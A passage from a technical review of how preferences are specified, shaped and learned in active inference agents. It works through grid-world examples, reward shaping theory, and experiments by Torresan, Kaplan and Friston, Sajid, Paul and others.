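*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer formulation that keeps the link between states and observations by multiplying both sets of preferences into a model that retains the true sensor probabilities. Each preference is treated as an exponentiated reward. The same preferences produce different behaviour depending on which entropy terms the designer adds to the objective. Without any of these terms, the agent can settle on a plan that relies on lucky outcomes. Adding a term that penalises uncertainty about actions makes the agent maximise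 expected reward, and further terms make it minimise risk or the full expected free energy. In three grid worlds, the full version did better than versions that left out some of the terms. Precision is a separate setting because it changes the preferences, not the objective.

### Hard or soft

Torresan and colleagues call preferences hard if nearly all the probability is on one state, and soft if it is spread over two or more. Hard preferences are the state preferences that require the least knowledge from the designer, who only has to name the goal.

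Suppose the exit has a probability of 0.994 and each of the other six open cells has a probability of 0.001. Every step spent away from the exit then has a penalty 6.9 higher than a step spent there. Over six steps, an agent that leaves the start spends five away from the exit, while an agent that stays spends all six away, so leaving is better. Over five steps or fewer, the two options tie. The critical horizon is therefore 6, one less than with Manhattan distance.

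Below that horizon, the preferences give no guidance, so an agent that breaks ties at random wanders along the corridor until the exit comes within its horizon. It reaches the exit after an average of 10 moves with a horizon of five, 33 with a horizon of three, and 76 with a horizon of one. This is still better than using Manhattan distance, under which a one-step planner that always takes the best-scoring action stays at the start forever. But random wandering soon becomes impractical in larger mazes, because the average time to wander down a corridor grows with the square of its length.

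The improvement comes from making all cells other than the exit equally probable under the prior preferences, and it doesn't depend on how much probability the exit has. If the exit's probability falls to 0.4 and each other cell has 0.1, the critical horizon is still 6. The softmax of Manhattan distance at a precision of 10 puts 0.99995 of the probability on the exit, which is a hard preference by any standard, but the critical horizon is still 7 because precision doesn't affect it. The probabilities of the other cells are tiny, but the ratios between them are large, and those ratios create the trap. A designer therefore has to look at the log probabilities to know whether hard preferences contain a trap.

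The other cells can't have a probability of exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so staying at the start and walking to the exit would both have an infinite penalty, and the agent could not rank them.

Hard preferences can also favor plans with uncertain outcomes. Torresan and colleagues explain that a plan's risk is lower when the agent doesn't know where the plan leads, because a prediction spread over many states diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong state does. With the hard goal above, a step that certainly leaves the agent at the start has a risk of 6.9, while a step that could end in any of the seven cells with equal probability has a risk of 4.0. This difference might help an agent leave a trap, but it can also make an unexplored plan that never reaches the goal look attractive. Soft preferences reduce the effect. With Manhattan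 distance at a precision of 1, the two steps differ in risk by 1.8 instead of 2.9.

### Fixed or changing over time

The designer can also give the agent a different preference distribution at each time step, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. In the walled grid, the preferred cell would be (0,1) at step one, (0,2) at step two, and so on round the wall to the exit at step six. Even a one-step planner with hard preferences gets out, because the preferred cell is always one move away.

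This works only if the chain of intermediate goals is correct. A chain that runs through the wall would make (1,0) the goal at step one, but the agent can't enter that cell. With hard preferences, the agent then has no preference among the cells it can reach. With soft preferences based on the Manhattan distance to the current intermediate goal, the start is closer to (1,0) than (0,1) is, so the agent stays at the start and is trapped again.

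The agent can also fall behind the chain. If its first move fails, the preferred cell at step two is two moves away, and a one-step planner with hard preferences can't tell that moving up would help. It will never catch up, because the preferred cell and the agent both advance one cell per step. With a soft chain, the agent can still reach the exit after one lost move. It follows one cell behind and arrives at step seven, provided the exit stays preferred after step six. Torresan and colleagues tested hard and soft chains in an open grid, where chains raised the success rate but reduced what the agents learned about the grid.

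Preferences can also change with the agent's condition rather than with time. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) tested giving more weight to simulated agents' preferences about their more urgent bodily need. In the original layouts, this improved survival where the unmodified agent struggled but lowered it where that agent was already coping. The suggested explanation is that reweighting commits the agent too strongly to one need. The reweighted agents also visited a narrower range of bodily states, so they learned little about the rest.

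### How much of the plan is in the preferences

The table gives the cost of each cell on the route, from the start to the exit.

| Preferences | Costs along the route | Critical horizon at the start | One-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7 | Stays at the start |
| Goal only | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | Wanders at random |
| Manhattan distance, start penalised by 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | Stops at (0,1), where the critical horizon is 4 |
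| Walking distance | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | Reaches the exit in six moves |
| Chain of hard intermediate goals | 0 for the cell due at that step, 1 for the others | 1 | Reaches the exit in six moves if none fails |

The two preferences that take a one-step planner to the exit come from someone who already knew the way. The same is true of any fixed preferences without local minima, because they contain a complete route from every cell, though not necessarily the shortest. If every cell except the exit has a neighbour with a lower cost, an agent that keeps moving to the lowest-cost neighbour will always reach the exit, because the cost falls at every move and the number of cells is finite.

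To work out walking distances, the designer searches backwards from the exit, marking the exit 0, its open neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until every cell has a number. This is quick for seven cells, but in a large environment it is the planning problem that the agent was supposed to solve. An agent's success with preferences based on these distances is therefore little evidence of how well it plans.

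Even a designer who knew only that the start was a bad place to wait could reduce the horizon needed from seven to four. For many tasks, a few such corrections to the preferences and a moderate horizon seem a better choice than perfect preferences or a very deep search.

### Subgoals from a map of the maze

The agent can also work out the preferences itself from what it has learned. Kaplan and Friston (2018), in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, simulated a person exploring an eight-by-eight maze on a screen by moving their eyes. The simulated person could see only whether the current location was open or closed. They could move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and they planned only two moves ahead, which gave 25 policies. The target was much more than two moves away.

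Their method calculates how easily something drifting at random through the maze would get from one location to another. It has four steps.

1. Build a matrix L, the graph Laplacian, from the agent's beliefs about the maze. The entry for moving from location j to location i is the probability that i is open, if one action leads from j to i, and zero otherwise. Each diagonal entry is minus the sum of the others in its column, so that no probability is lost.
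2. Take the matrix exponential, T = exp(L). Each column of T then gives the probability of being in each location after drifting from one location for one unit of time.
3. Give each location i the cost below. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.
4. Choose the best two-move policy, carry it out, and recalculate the costs from the new location.

$$\text{cost}(i) = 16\,\big[(T s_{\text{now}})_i < e^{-3}\big] - \ln\,(T s_{\text{goal}})_i$$

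The vector $s_{\text{now}}$ marks the agent's location and $s_{\text{goal}}$ the target. The second term is low for locations that are easy to reach from the target. The first adds a large penalty to any location that a drifter from the agent's position would occupy with a probability below about 0.05. The cheapest location is therefore one that is close to the agent and also as well connected to the target as possible. (The published formula has an extra 1 on the diagonal of L. Leaving it out makes the entries of T probabilities, which is how Kaplan and Friston describe them.)

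In the walled grid, the second term falls at every step from the start to the exit (8.2, 6.5, 4.8, 3.3, 2.1, 1.2, 0.6), because something drifting from the exit also has to go round the wall. Something drifting from the start is at the start with probability 0.52, at (0,1) with 0.31, at (0,2) with 0.12 and at (1,2) with only 0.04, so the penalty begins three moves away. The best location is (0,2), two moves from the start. After the agent gets there and recalculates, the best location is (2,2), and after that the exit.

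In Kaplan and Friston's maze, an agent that knew the layout well took the shortest path to the target. An agent with less experience needed about 16 seconds of simulated exploration before it could navigate without entering closed locations. An agent with no experience arrived soonest because it took illegal shortcuts through the walls. When the agent had to explore a new maze while seeking the target, it found the shortest path on its fourth attempt, with each attempt lasting 16 eye movements. The calculation produced the intermediate goals, which nobody had specified in advance.

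The designer specifies only the target, because the agent supplies the map. Planning is still needed, and it happens in the matrix exponential, which Kaplan and Friston describe as a simple form of backward induction. They present the rule as one heuristic among many. They say that reapplying it after every two moves will inevitably bring the agent to the target, but they don't prove this, and results from one maze are weak evidence that it holds for other layouts.

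*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* presents a later method that finds intermediate goals in a related way. The method starts with a matrix of how much the agent can expect to visit each state from each starting state, then clusters this matrix to group the states into regions. In a nine-by-nine grid with five rooms, the regions matched the rooms. The agent then learns how to get from each region to a bottleneck state in the next. It plans over regions instead of individual states, so a short plan can cover a very long sequence of moves. The method also worked on tasks with continuous movement, such as driving a car out of a valley.

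### What reward shaping guarantees

Reinforcement learning has a similar practice called reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. Badly chosen rewards can change what the agent ends up doing. For instance, if it gets a bonus for every step towards the goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that are safe. They take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move:

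$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \lambda\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here λ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The best way to act under R′ is then also the best under R, whatever Φ is. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Along any path, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains, and an agent that goes in a circle gains nothing from the potential. For an episode of fixed length, the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) also subtract Φ(end) at the last step. Every plan's total then changes by the same amount, so a nearly optimal plan stays just as close to optimal. The proof also allows the potential to change over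 time.

A good potential also contains much of the solution. If Φ is the true value of each state, the agent only needs to look one step ahead to choose an action. Wiewiora (2003) proved that potential-based rewards have the same effect on a learner's updates as setting its initial value estimates from the potential, so the designer is in effect supplying a first guess at those values.

Torresan and colleagues compare goal shaping with reward shaping, but the guarantee that potential-based reward shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply to ordinary preference distributions. If a designer changes the cost of each cell s by Δ(s), the change is potential-based only if Δ(s′) equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), apart from a constant, for every possible move from s to s′. When the agent stays put, the difference is zero, so Δ must be the same for every cell and the preferences don't change. Giving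 each time step its own preferences doesn't help, because two neighbouring cells can both lead to the same next cell, which forces their potentials to be equal.

Preferences meant to guide an agent can change which plans are best. In the walled grid, with six moves per episode, an agent that prefers only the exit does best to walk there. If the designer replaces this goal with Manhattan distance to the exit, staying at the start becomes the best plan. In the open grid of Torresan and colleagues, six routes reach the goal equally fast, but a hard chain of intermediate goals makes only one of them best.

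The guarantee does hold for preferences over pairs of successive states, because those can score a change in potential. For a given plan, the preferences affect expected free energy only through the average of −ln C. Adding the change in potential to them therefore shifts every plan's score by the same amount, once the last step is corrected, and does not change the information gain. These preferences need a larger table, because the agent has to keep track of its previous state as well as its present one.

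An agent that plans only a few steps ahead benefits because its horizon ends before the correction applies, so the potential of the last state it foresees still counts. In the walled grid, suppose each time step spent away from the exit carries a penalty of 1 and the designer adds the change in Manhattan distance. Over five steps, the total penalty is 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 for leaving and 5 for staying. Over four steps, both total 4. The critical horizon is therefore 5, compared with 7 when the same distance serves directly as the preference. In an episode of six moves, walking to the exit is still the best plan.

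## What intermediate goals gain and cost in a grid-world test

In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues compared hard and soft preferences, each with and without goal shaping, in agents that had to learn where their moves led. The agents started in one corner of the open three-by-three grid, with the goal in the opposite corner. They updated B, their transition table, only at the end of each episode.

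Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves. Reaching the goal took at least four, so one wasted move meant failure. Of the 256 possible policies, only the six with two moves right and two moves down succeed, so an agent choosing a policy at random would reach the goal in 2.3% of episodes. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

This grid has no walls, so the Manhattan distance to the goal is also the walking distance. The agents also planned to the end of the episode, so the trap in the walled grid can't occur here. An agent that fails has either not yet learned where its moves lead or misjudged its policies, and the experiment can be used to study only those two problems.

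### Success with and without shaping

| Preferences | Agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, and below 100% in several episodes even after the seventeenth |
| Soft, without shaping | A sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| Hard, without shaping | A smaller drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |

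Torresan and colleagues also report that agents without shaping reached the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% of the time with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, since they come from maps of how often the agents occupied each cell. They can't be success rates per episode, which were far higher. An agent can be at the goal only at the last of its five steps, so the highest possible share is 20%. If the figures are shares of time steps, soft-goal agents succeeded in about 75% of episodes and hard-goal agents in about 71%, a difference of eight episodes out of 200 per agent. With ten agents of each kind, a gap that small could be chance. The advantage of shaping is much larger and much less likely to be chance.

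The drop near episode 50 also appeared in an earlier study by the same group, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025). In that study, agents with a single fixed goal in the same grid reached 100% success by about episode 38, fell below 50% in some later episodes, and stayed mostly above 60% from about episode 60. The study compared agents that remembered their past actions with agents that had to infer them from what they saw. Both kinds showed the drop, although it was deeper in those without the memory, so a lack of memory can't be the whole cause. The December experiment used only agents that couldn't remember their past actions.

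Kouw, in *Effects of dynamic goal prior specification on grid-world agent trajectories*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Making the goal vaguer had a large effect on a grid-world agent's behaviour, while "dynamicity", presumably how much the goal changes over time, had only a small one. However, Kouw measured effects on the agent's path, which may not change how often the agent arrives. The value of a chain of intermediate goals also depends on the task, and was probably greatest in the experiment by Torresan and colleagues, where the chain was correct and the agent had no moves to spare.

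### Why an untried policy can look good

Torresan and colleagues trace the failures without shaping to the low risk of uncertain predictions. Risk over states splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}[Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,C(s)] = E_{Q(s|\pi)}[-\ln C(s)] - H[Q(s|\pi)]$$

The first part is the average cost of the states the agent predicts. The second is the entropy of the prediction, which is subtracted, so uncertainty in the prediction lowers the total.

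Suppose the preferences put 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight cells. If the agent has no idea where a policy leads, it gives each cell a probability of one ninth. The average surprisal under the preferences is then 4.1 nats, and subtracting the entropy of 2.2 nats leaves a risk of 1.9. If the agent instead puts 0.92 on one wrong cell and 0.01 on each of the others, the risk is 4.1. If it is certain of the wrong cell, the risk is 4.6.

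The discount does harm because it can make vague policies look better than a successful policy, not just better than policies known to fail. With a fixed goal, even a successful policy spends three of its four moves away from the goal. If the agent knows exactly where such a policy leads, the policy's total risk is three times 4.6 plus 0.08 for the final step, or 13.9. A policy about which the agent knows nothing has a total risk of 7.6. Even a vague policy with no chance of success can have a lower risk than the successful one. If the agent spreads its prediction at every step evenly over four cells that exclude the goal, the total is 12.9.

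Repeating the same sums for all four kinds of preference shows which have this problem. The soft preferences here use Manhattan distance at a precision of 1, and the chains follow one route to the goal.

| Total risk over four moves | Known policy that follows the route to the goal | Known policy that stays at the start | Policy with all nine cells equally likely at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
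| Hard, with shaping | 0.3 | 18.4 | 7.6 |
| Soft, with shaping | 3.5 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Soft, without shaping | 9.3 | 19.3 | 2.5 |
| Hard, without shaping | 13.9 | 18.4 | 7.6 |

Only the hard chain gives the successful policy the lowest risk. It has one preferred cell for every step, so a policy that visits those cells accumulates almost no risk along the way. No policy can match a soft chain as closely, because a soft chain spreads its preference over several cells at each step, while deterministic moves put the agent in just one. In the experiment by Torresan and colleagues, the plotted policies of the soft-chain agents settled at a risk between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between those that reached the goal and those that didn't. The values of 3.5 and 2.1 in the table fit that range.

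According to Torresan and colleagues, soft preferences limit the problem when there is no shaping. This holds for single steps near the goal. Certain arrival in a cell next to the goal has a risk of 1.8 under soft preferences and 4.6 under hard ones, so the advantage of a completely vague prediction over it falls from 2.7 to 1.2. Over the whole episode, the benefit of soft preferences disappears, at least at a precision of 1, because the cells near the start now carry more risk. The vague policy beats the successful one by 6.8 with soft preferences and by 6.3 with hard ones.

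Raising the precision helps because vagueness still lowers the risk by the same amount, while getting closer to the goal lowers it by more. At a precision of 3, the vague policy's advantage falls to 2.8, and above about 4.4 the successful policy has the lower risk. By then the goal has about 98% of the probability, so these preferences would count as hard. Preferences help if they rise steeply enough with every step towards the goal, and spreading the probability more widely does not help in itself. This may be why the soft preferences did only slightly better in the experiment and had the larger drop near episode 50.

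The timing of the drop also fits this explanation. At first, the agent's predictions are vague for every policy, so all policies have low risk. As the agent practises the routes to the goal, its predictions for those routes become more precise and their risk rises, while the policies it has neglected keep their low risk. In the agents without shaping, risk rose for roughly the first 60 episodes and then levelled off. The earlier study reported that some failing policies had surprisingly low risk, but left the reason for future work.

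### How the agents succeeded anyway

If the choice of policy depended on risk alone, agents without shaping should have done much worse than 60%. They did better partly because each policy's score also includes the variational free energy, F. F is high for policies whose consequences the agent can't predict well, so it partly cancels their low risk. Even so, some failing policies ended up more probable than some successful ones.

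The rule for choosing actions, which adds up the probabilities of all policies with the same next action, also helped the agent succeed. Suppose each of the six successful policies has a probability of 0.08, one failing policy that begins with a move up has 0.12, and the other 249 policies share the remaining 0.40 equally. An agent that followed its most probable policy would move up, bump into the edge and fail. But three of the successful policies begin with a move right and three with a move down, so those two actions each get a total of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for moving up and 0.10 for moving left. The agent therefore correctly starts by moving right or down.

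The same rule could keep an agent trapped in the walled grid, but here it helps because the successful policies begin the same way. It doesn't always prevent failure, though. Torresan and colleagues found that in individual agents without shaping, the probability of wrong actions rose and fell in cycles. Occasionally a wrong action became slightly more probable than the alternatives, and the agent missed the goal.

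The agents learned from those mistakes, because trying a neglected policy showed them where it led and removed the discount. The probabilities of some failing policies declined from about episode 160, most clearly in the hard-goal agents. Torresan and colleagues conclude that risk implicitly encourages exploration, in addition to the terms that explicitly reward information. This learning makes the problem milder than a distance trap, in which an agent's preferences keep it behind a wall and it learns nothing that would change its behavior.

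Before this experiment, *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) had already linked matching a target distribution to exploration. It points out that an agent which minimises the divergence between its inputs and its preferences also maximises the entropy of its inputs, and so seeks out rare ones. Whether the agent learns anything from this depends on where the entropy comes from. Nuijten and de Vries split the entropy of a predicted next state into two parts, the randomness of the world and the information that the next state would give about the agent's model. In the three-by-three grid, moves always have the same result, so any uncertainty about them comes from what the agent has yet to learn. On a slippery floor, some uncertainty would remain however much the agent learned. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a related reward,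 for outcomes that are hard to predict, which an agent can keep earning from a display of random digits without learning anything about the world.

Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, observed the same pull towards uncertain moves in a planner that had no explicit reward for learning about transitions but still had a term favouring uncertain next states. In one condition, Waldeck also stopped the planner from updating its table, so it could never learn where the uncertain moves led. It still took the uncertain route in all 300 episodes, and that route happened to lead to the goal. In a grid where the uncertain moves led nowhere, the same pull would presumably have kept the agent away from the goal for good.

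### What shaped agents fail to learn

Shaping leaves agents with a poorer model of the grid. Torresan and colleagues compared each agent's learned transition probabilities with the true ones and found that agents without shaping had learned about more of the grid. The shaped agents settled on one of the six routes, while the others eventually found all six.

The grid has nine cells with four actions each, so an agent has 36 transitions to learn. A single successful route uses four of them, and the six routes together use 12. If an agent with a hard chain succeeds in every episode from the eighth on, it makes the same four moves 193 times and has at most 28 earlier moves in which to learn the other transitions. Agents without shaping also learn from their failures, which include moves that no successful route contains.

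None of this matters while the task stays the same, and the shaped agent is better for a robot that will make only one trip. Strong guidance also may not always narrow what an agent learns. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* found narrower learning in its reweighted agents, but the effect did not reappear in additional layouts.

### Would unshaped agents cope better with a blocked path?

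Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents without shaping might be more robust if one or more paths to the goal were blocked, because these agents have learned more about the grid. They did not test this, and no 2026 experiment appears to have tested it directly.

The suggestion is plausible. Suppose a shaped agent has learned the route right, right, down, down, and an obstacle then appears in the top right corner. Five of the six routes remain open, and one of them (right, down, right, down) misses only one of the agent's intermediate goals. If the agent knew where those moves led, this route would have a total risk of 4.9, well below the 7.6 of a completely unknown policy, and the old intermediate goals would do little harm. But the agent may never have moved down from the top middle cell, so it has no reason to expect that this move leads anywhere useful.

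How quickly an agent detects the obstacle also matters. Active inference agents that store their model in tables usually learn by counting how often each move led to each cell. After 193 successful moves into the corner, a shaped agent would need roughly 193 failures to judge the move more likely to fail than to work. If an agent without shaping spread 150 successful episodes evenly over the six routes, it would have made that move only about 25 times, so about 25 failures would be enough. Both numbers are large for such a simple change, and a learning rule that gradually reduces the weight of old counts might matter more than the choice of preferences.

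In *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) studied agents that walk from home to food each day through a grid whose barriers partly change overnight. These agents are not based on active inference. Those that kept a map, and updated it with methods designed for a changing world, needed far fewer steps than simple agents that mixed random moves with moves towards the food. In large and difficult grids they were more than 20 times as efficient. The advantage held only while the barriers didn't change too much and the agent's sense of its own position was not too poor. Madani and colleagues note that any learned map is biased towards the places the agent has explored, which is the weakness that Torresan and colleagues expect in shaped agents. However, Madani and colleagues did not compare agents that had followed a prescribed route with agents that had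 found their own.

In Waldeck's main experiment, the agent could take a short route that ended on ice, where it had an even chance of reaching the goal or sliding into a dead end, or a safe detour of seven moves whose transitions it mostly didn't know. Agents that minimised the full expected free energy took the detour in all 300 episodes. Agents that planned on preferences alone took the ice every time, so they never learned that a safe route existed, and they reached the goal in about 146 episodes. An agent may therefore find an alternative only if it is willing to learn about unfamiliar moves. But none of Waldeck's agents had intermediate goals, and no route closed after training. Waldeck adds that the advantage depends on the agent surviving its exploration, on the unknown region being small, and on the new knowledge changing the best route.

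A third study, *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, changed the goal instead of the paths. Its agents learned a maze and then travelled to a series of new goals without relearning it. The version that planned over regions reached every goal in three mazes, while the version that planned over single states reached all five in the smallest maze, two of five in the middle one and none of six in the largest. This shows how useful planning over regions can be when the goal changes. A blocked path would be a harder test because it would make part of the learned model wrong, whereas a new goal leaves the model valid.

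The three-by-three grid would be enough for a direct test. After 200 episodes, the experimenter could block one cell on the shaped agents' route and count how many episodes each kind of agent needs to recover. Half of the shaped agents would keep their old chain of preferences, and half would switch to a fixed preference for the goal. If both halves recovered slowly, the cause would be what they had failed to learn. If only the half with the old chain recovered slowly, the cause would be the preferences, which a designer can replace much more easily.

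## Learning the preferences from experience or from demonstrations

Someone who already knew a route supplied the chains of intermediate goals that worked well in the open grid. When nobody knows a route, or when the agent sees camera images instead of numbered cells, it has to learn its preferences from its own history, from rewards or from recordings of an expert. The agent's own history is the easiest of these to collect, but it contains no information about what the designer wants.

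### Counting what happened

The simplest method keeps a count for each outcome. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over other probability distributions, and its parameters behave like counts. If outcome i has a count of $c_i$, its expected preference is

$$C_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

An agent can learn its preferences without a reward or an expert by counting how often each outcome occurs. The counts usually all start at 1, which makes the preferences uniform. After each episode, the agent adds a fixed amount, the learning rate, to an outcome's count for each time that outcome occurred. It then plans the next episode with the new preferences.

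In 2019, Sajid and colleagues had an agent learn its preferences from experience on a three-by-three frozen lake with a frisbee in one cell and a hole in another. The agent couldn't leave either cell after entering it, so it kept observing the same score until the 15-move limit. In some runs it fell into the hole first and came to prefer the negative score it kept observing, while in others it found the frisbee first and came to prefer that. In a further version, the agent also had to learn which observations each state produces. This made every cell worth visiting at first, but after five trials the agent went straight to the hole.

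An agent with fixed preferences for the frisbee and against the hole scored an average of 99.9 out of 100 in the same lake. An agent with flat preferences that it couldn't change scored 50, because it ended up at the frisbee and in the hole equally often. Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it, so they don't regard the hole-seeking agent as a failure, though a designer who wanted it to reach the frisbee would.

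In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to agents that see images. Their version, Pepper, trains a neural network to model the environment, freezes the network, and then counts how often the agent visits each of the network's internal state categories. They tested Pepper on a 16-by-16 lake without rewards, where the map either stayed the same or changed at regular intervals.

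In the unchanging lake, all the agents kept to a small patch in every episode. The experimenters measured exploration by how far an agent's path in one episode strayed from its path in another, and compared the results with those of agents without learned preferences. The paths of agents with learned state preferences varied most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, these agents went back to heading for one of two favourite locations.

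In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, Pepper agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Neither environment had a goal, so these results show what the agents came to prefer but not whether they could solve a task.

### How a habit becomes the goal

The frozen lake is the clearest experimental case of an agent learning to prefer a trap, because the frisbee was just as easy to reach as the hole. An agent that starts with a preference for the right goal can still learn to prefer a trap. Suppose the designer of the walled grid gives the exit an initial count of 100 and every other open cell a count of 1, and the agent adds 1 to the count of its current cell at every step. If a closed door, for example, holds the agent at the start for a while, the horizon it needs to leave grows.

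| Steps already spent at the start | 0 | 9 | 49 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical horizon | 6 | 11 | 34 | None |

An agent with a horizon of ten will therefore stay put if the door opens after nine steps. After 99 steps, the start has the same count as the exit, so it is no longer a local minimum. Searching deeper then can't give the agent a reason to leave, because it scores no state better than the start.

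Forgetting old experience weakens a habit. When Pepper's agents kept only the counts from the last five episodes, they learned preferences and later unlearned them, and they explored more consistently even on an unchanging map. But forgetting doesn't give the agent a goal. In the walled grid, five episodes of 20 moves could still add 100 visits to the start's count, enough to outweigh the exit.

Sajid and colleagues themselves advise against using Pepper where a designer needs control over the agent, such as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone supervises how the agent learns its preferences. Little seems to have changed since then for agents that plan in small grids. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues listed learning preferences with a Dirichlet prior as future work.

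### Using rewards to learn where the goal is

The agent can safely use the same counting method to learn A, the table of what each state produces, instead of its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that learn A with Dirichlet counts and have fixed preferences over reward observations. A long stay in a dead end then makes the agent more certain that the dead end brings no reward, but doesn't change its preference for reward. The method fails if the agent often misjudges which state it is in, because it then adds the counts to the wrong states.

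The designer still has to choose the right outcome to reward. When Sajid and colleagues gave the hole a penalty and the frisbee no reward, the agent avoided both cells where the hole might be and never reached the frisbee. When they rewarded only the frisbee, the agent scored 99.5.

Learning which state brings the reward doesn't provide a way around obstacles. The result is a preference for the goal only, which in the walled grid requires a horizon of six. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, went further by adapting Z-learning, a method that Emanuel Todorov developed in control theory. Z-learning estimates how desirable each state is from the desirability of the states that follow it. Its data are triples of an observation, the reward received there and the next observation. After each move, the agent updates the desirability c of the observation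 it has just left:

$$c(o_t) \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,c(o_t) + \eta_t\, e^{r_t}\, c(o_{t+1})$$

The learning rate η falls slowly over time. If the reward $r_t$ is negative, $e^{r_t}$ is below 1, so a state's desirability shrinks with each step between it and the goal.

In the walled grid, suppose each step spent away from the exit has a reward of −1, the exit has a fixed desirability of 1, and the agent gathers its data by choosing among its five actions at random. The desirability of the start settles at about 0.0000008, and desirability rises roughly tenfold with each cell along the way out. These values lead the agent around the wall because it can only learn from moves it can make. A planner that looks one step ahead and always moves to the most desirable cell would reach the exit in six moves.

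The update also works against habits. If the agent waits at the start when η is close to 1, each step multiplies the start's desirability by about 0.37, whereas counting would have raised the agent's preference for the start. The desirability falls because each step carries a penalty. With a reward of zero, waiting would leave it unchanged.

Paul and colleagues tested a one-step planner with these preferences on grids of 100 to 900 cells, about half of them open, using 100 random seeds. The agent started each episode in a random cell and received ten points at the goal and a small penalty for each step. In the harder versions, they added 25% noise to both its moves and its observations.

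The one-step planner improved with practice, but it did less well than an agent that knew only the goal and planned 80 steps ahead by dynamic programming. That agent matched Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning method that also learns a model. When the goal moved every ten episodes, the one-step planner recovered faster than Q-learning, a simpler method without a model. Q-learning did worse than random moves in this test. The one-step planner was also slower than random moves in its first episodes.

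The way Paul and colleagues turn desirability into preferences may have limited their planner. They apply a softmax to c directly, so the cost of a cell is −c plus a constant. In the walled-grid example, the costs of the start and the next cell then differ by only 0.000007, which would barely affect an agent that samples its actions, as theirs did. Dividing each c by the sum of all the c values would give costs of 14.0, 11.8, 9.4, 7.1, 4.7, 2.4 and 0 along the route, up to a constant. This is only a possible explanation, because their rewards were different from those in the example.

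### Learning from an expert

With demonstrations, an agent can learn to prefer a goal it hasn't yet found. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) pointed out in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* that many active inference agents use the final goal as their preference at every time step. This works for some tasks, but what an agent should seek next often differs from what it should seek in the end. They therefore used recordings of an expert to learn which observations the agent should prefer given its present observation.

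The walled grid shows why the present observation matters. Suppose an expert walks around the wall once and waits at the exit for the rest of a 20-move episode. Counting the expert's positions gives 15 visits to the exit and one to every other open cell. A preference based on these counts again favors only the goal, because the counts don't include the order of the moves.

Counting pairs of successive positions keeps the order in which the expert visited them. At the start cell, the agent prefers to move to (0,1), from there to (0,2), and so on around the wall, so looking one step ahead is enough. Because the preferred cell depends on the agent's position, and not on the time step as in a hand-written chain of intermediate goals, a failed move delays the agent by only one step. However, the agent gets no guidance in places the expert never visited.

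Shin and colleagues also showed how to use such preferences without listing every policy. They wrote expected free energy recursively, as the score of one step plus the score of everything after it. Reinforcement learning defines the long-run value of a state in the same way, so expected free energy can serve as a negative value. A standard learning algorithm can then work with this reward for each step:

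$$R_t = \ln C(o_{t+1}) + \ln\frac{Q(s_{t+1}|o_{t+1})}{P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}$$

The first term is high when the next observation matches the preferences learned from the expert's behaviour. The second term, averaged over the possible observations, is the information gain. In their experiments, Shin and colleagues compared the learned preferences with a single global goal and with established inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. They judged their method comparable to the established ones.

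An agent that learns only from an expert can't turn its own bad habits into preferences, but it can pick up the expert's. It also can't improve its preferences by practising.

### Robots that see only pixels

*R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines demonstrations with the agent's own experience in a five-step method. Its agents controlled simulated robots from camera images and got no useful reward signal until they completed the task.

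1. Train a world model, a neural network that compresses the images into a hidden state and predicts how actions change it.
2. Record some expert episodes. R-AIF used about 22 for driving a car out of a valley, six for the Meta-World robot tasks and 40 for the robosuite ones.
3. After each episode, give every time step a preference rate ρ between −1 and 1. In a successful episode, ρ is highest where the agent reaches the goal and fades towards the beginning. In a failed one, it is most negative at the end and fades in the same way.
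4. Train a second network to predict the next preferred state, using these rates.
5. Train the agent's policy network to seek rewards and keep close to the predicted preferred states, with additional terms for exploration.

The loss for the second network, which training minimises, is

$$L_t = [\rho_t > 0]\; D_{KL}\big[q(s_t|o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t|s_{t-1})\big] - \rho_t\, \text{sim}(\hat s_t, s_t)$$

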